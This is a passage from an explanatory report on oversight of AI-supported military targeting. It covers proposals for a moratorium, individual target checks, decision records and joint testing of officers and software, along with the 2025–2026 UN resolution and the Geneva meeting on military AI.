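Human Rights Watch proposes the broadest measure, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had met conditions including meaningful human control and reliable, explainable systems. The moratorium would stop officers from approving people as targets based on a score. It is less clear whether it would cover software that only checks for civilians, and states would need to decide whether such checks form part of the "basis" for a strike.

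More modest proposals would keep the software and add checks. The most important is to verify each target individually, using at least one source that doesn't depend on the same database or phone. An error rate for a whole list cannot show whether the man in this apartment is a fighter. Individual checks take staff, but perhaps not an impossible number. If each takes 15 minutes, 1,000 targets need:

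1,000 × 15 ÷ 60 = 250 hours

About 21 people could do that in one 12-hour day. Difficult cases would take much longer. An army that couldn't finish in time could postpone the unchecked strikes.

Armies could also record what the commander saw, including the estimate, its range, any warnings, the alternatives offered and the software version. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a conference in Spain on responsible military AI recommended documenting decisions so that others can trace who was accountable. Such records could have established whether AI helped select the target in Al-Qaim. However, a record of how long a warning was on the screen would not show whether anyone considered it.

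Shoker and Dorsey want officers and software to be tested together. These tests should run at a wartime pace and include correct warnings as well as planted errors, since a test that rewards only scepticism would not reveal when officers dismiss a correct warning. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

Developers tend to advertise speed and lethality, but a lawyer can't tell from either whether a system's users notice a school. According to Human Rights Watch, British forces tried out a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, with claims that it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and help double the army's lethality.

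Language models need a separate evaluation for legal compliance. Evaluators can check whether a model recognises protected sites, reports conflicting evidence, and gives the same advice when only the wording changes, but they can't certify its answer in a close case. Shoker and Dorsey would require states to show before deployment that a system can operate within the law, and companies to disclose enough for states to do so. This is sensible because only armies and their suppliers have the data.

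### What states have agreed

Until recently, international talks on military AI dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, as Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) explains. Systems that leave the final decision to a person received much less attention. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to report on military AI more broadly, and in December 2025 it called a three-day meeting to discuss his findings.

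The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the 2025 resolution, which passed by 167 votes to five with five abstentions, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. It said the new one risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

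The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). India told the other participants that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports. Few governments would disagree. Israel also says its officers make the final decision, so agreeing that humans are responsible does little to settle how long an officer must spend on a target or what evidence an army must keep.

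States have been slower to accept more specific commitments. Only 35 of the 80 states at the conference in Spain signed its recommendations, according to Ermert. Human Rights Watch argues that the language on "responsibility" in earlier declarations is so general that it may obscure duties states already have.

The Geneva meeting was an exchange of views, not a negotiation. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had to prepare a factual summary for that autumn's session of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the talks could lead to a more permanent forum, though the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. The United States and Israel, whose forces used AI-supported targeting in Iran and Gaza, voted against holding the talks.
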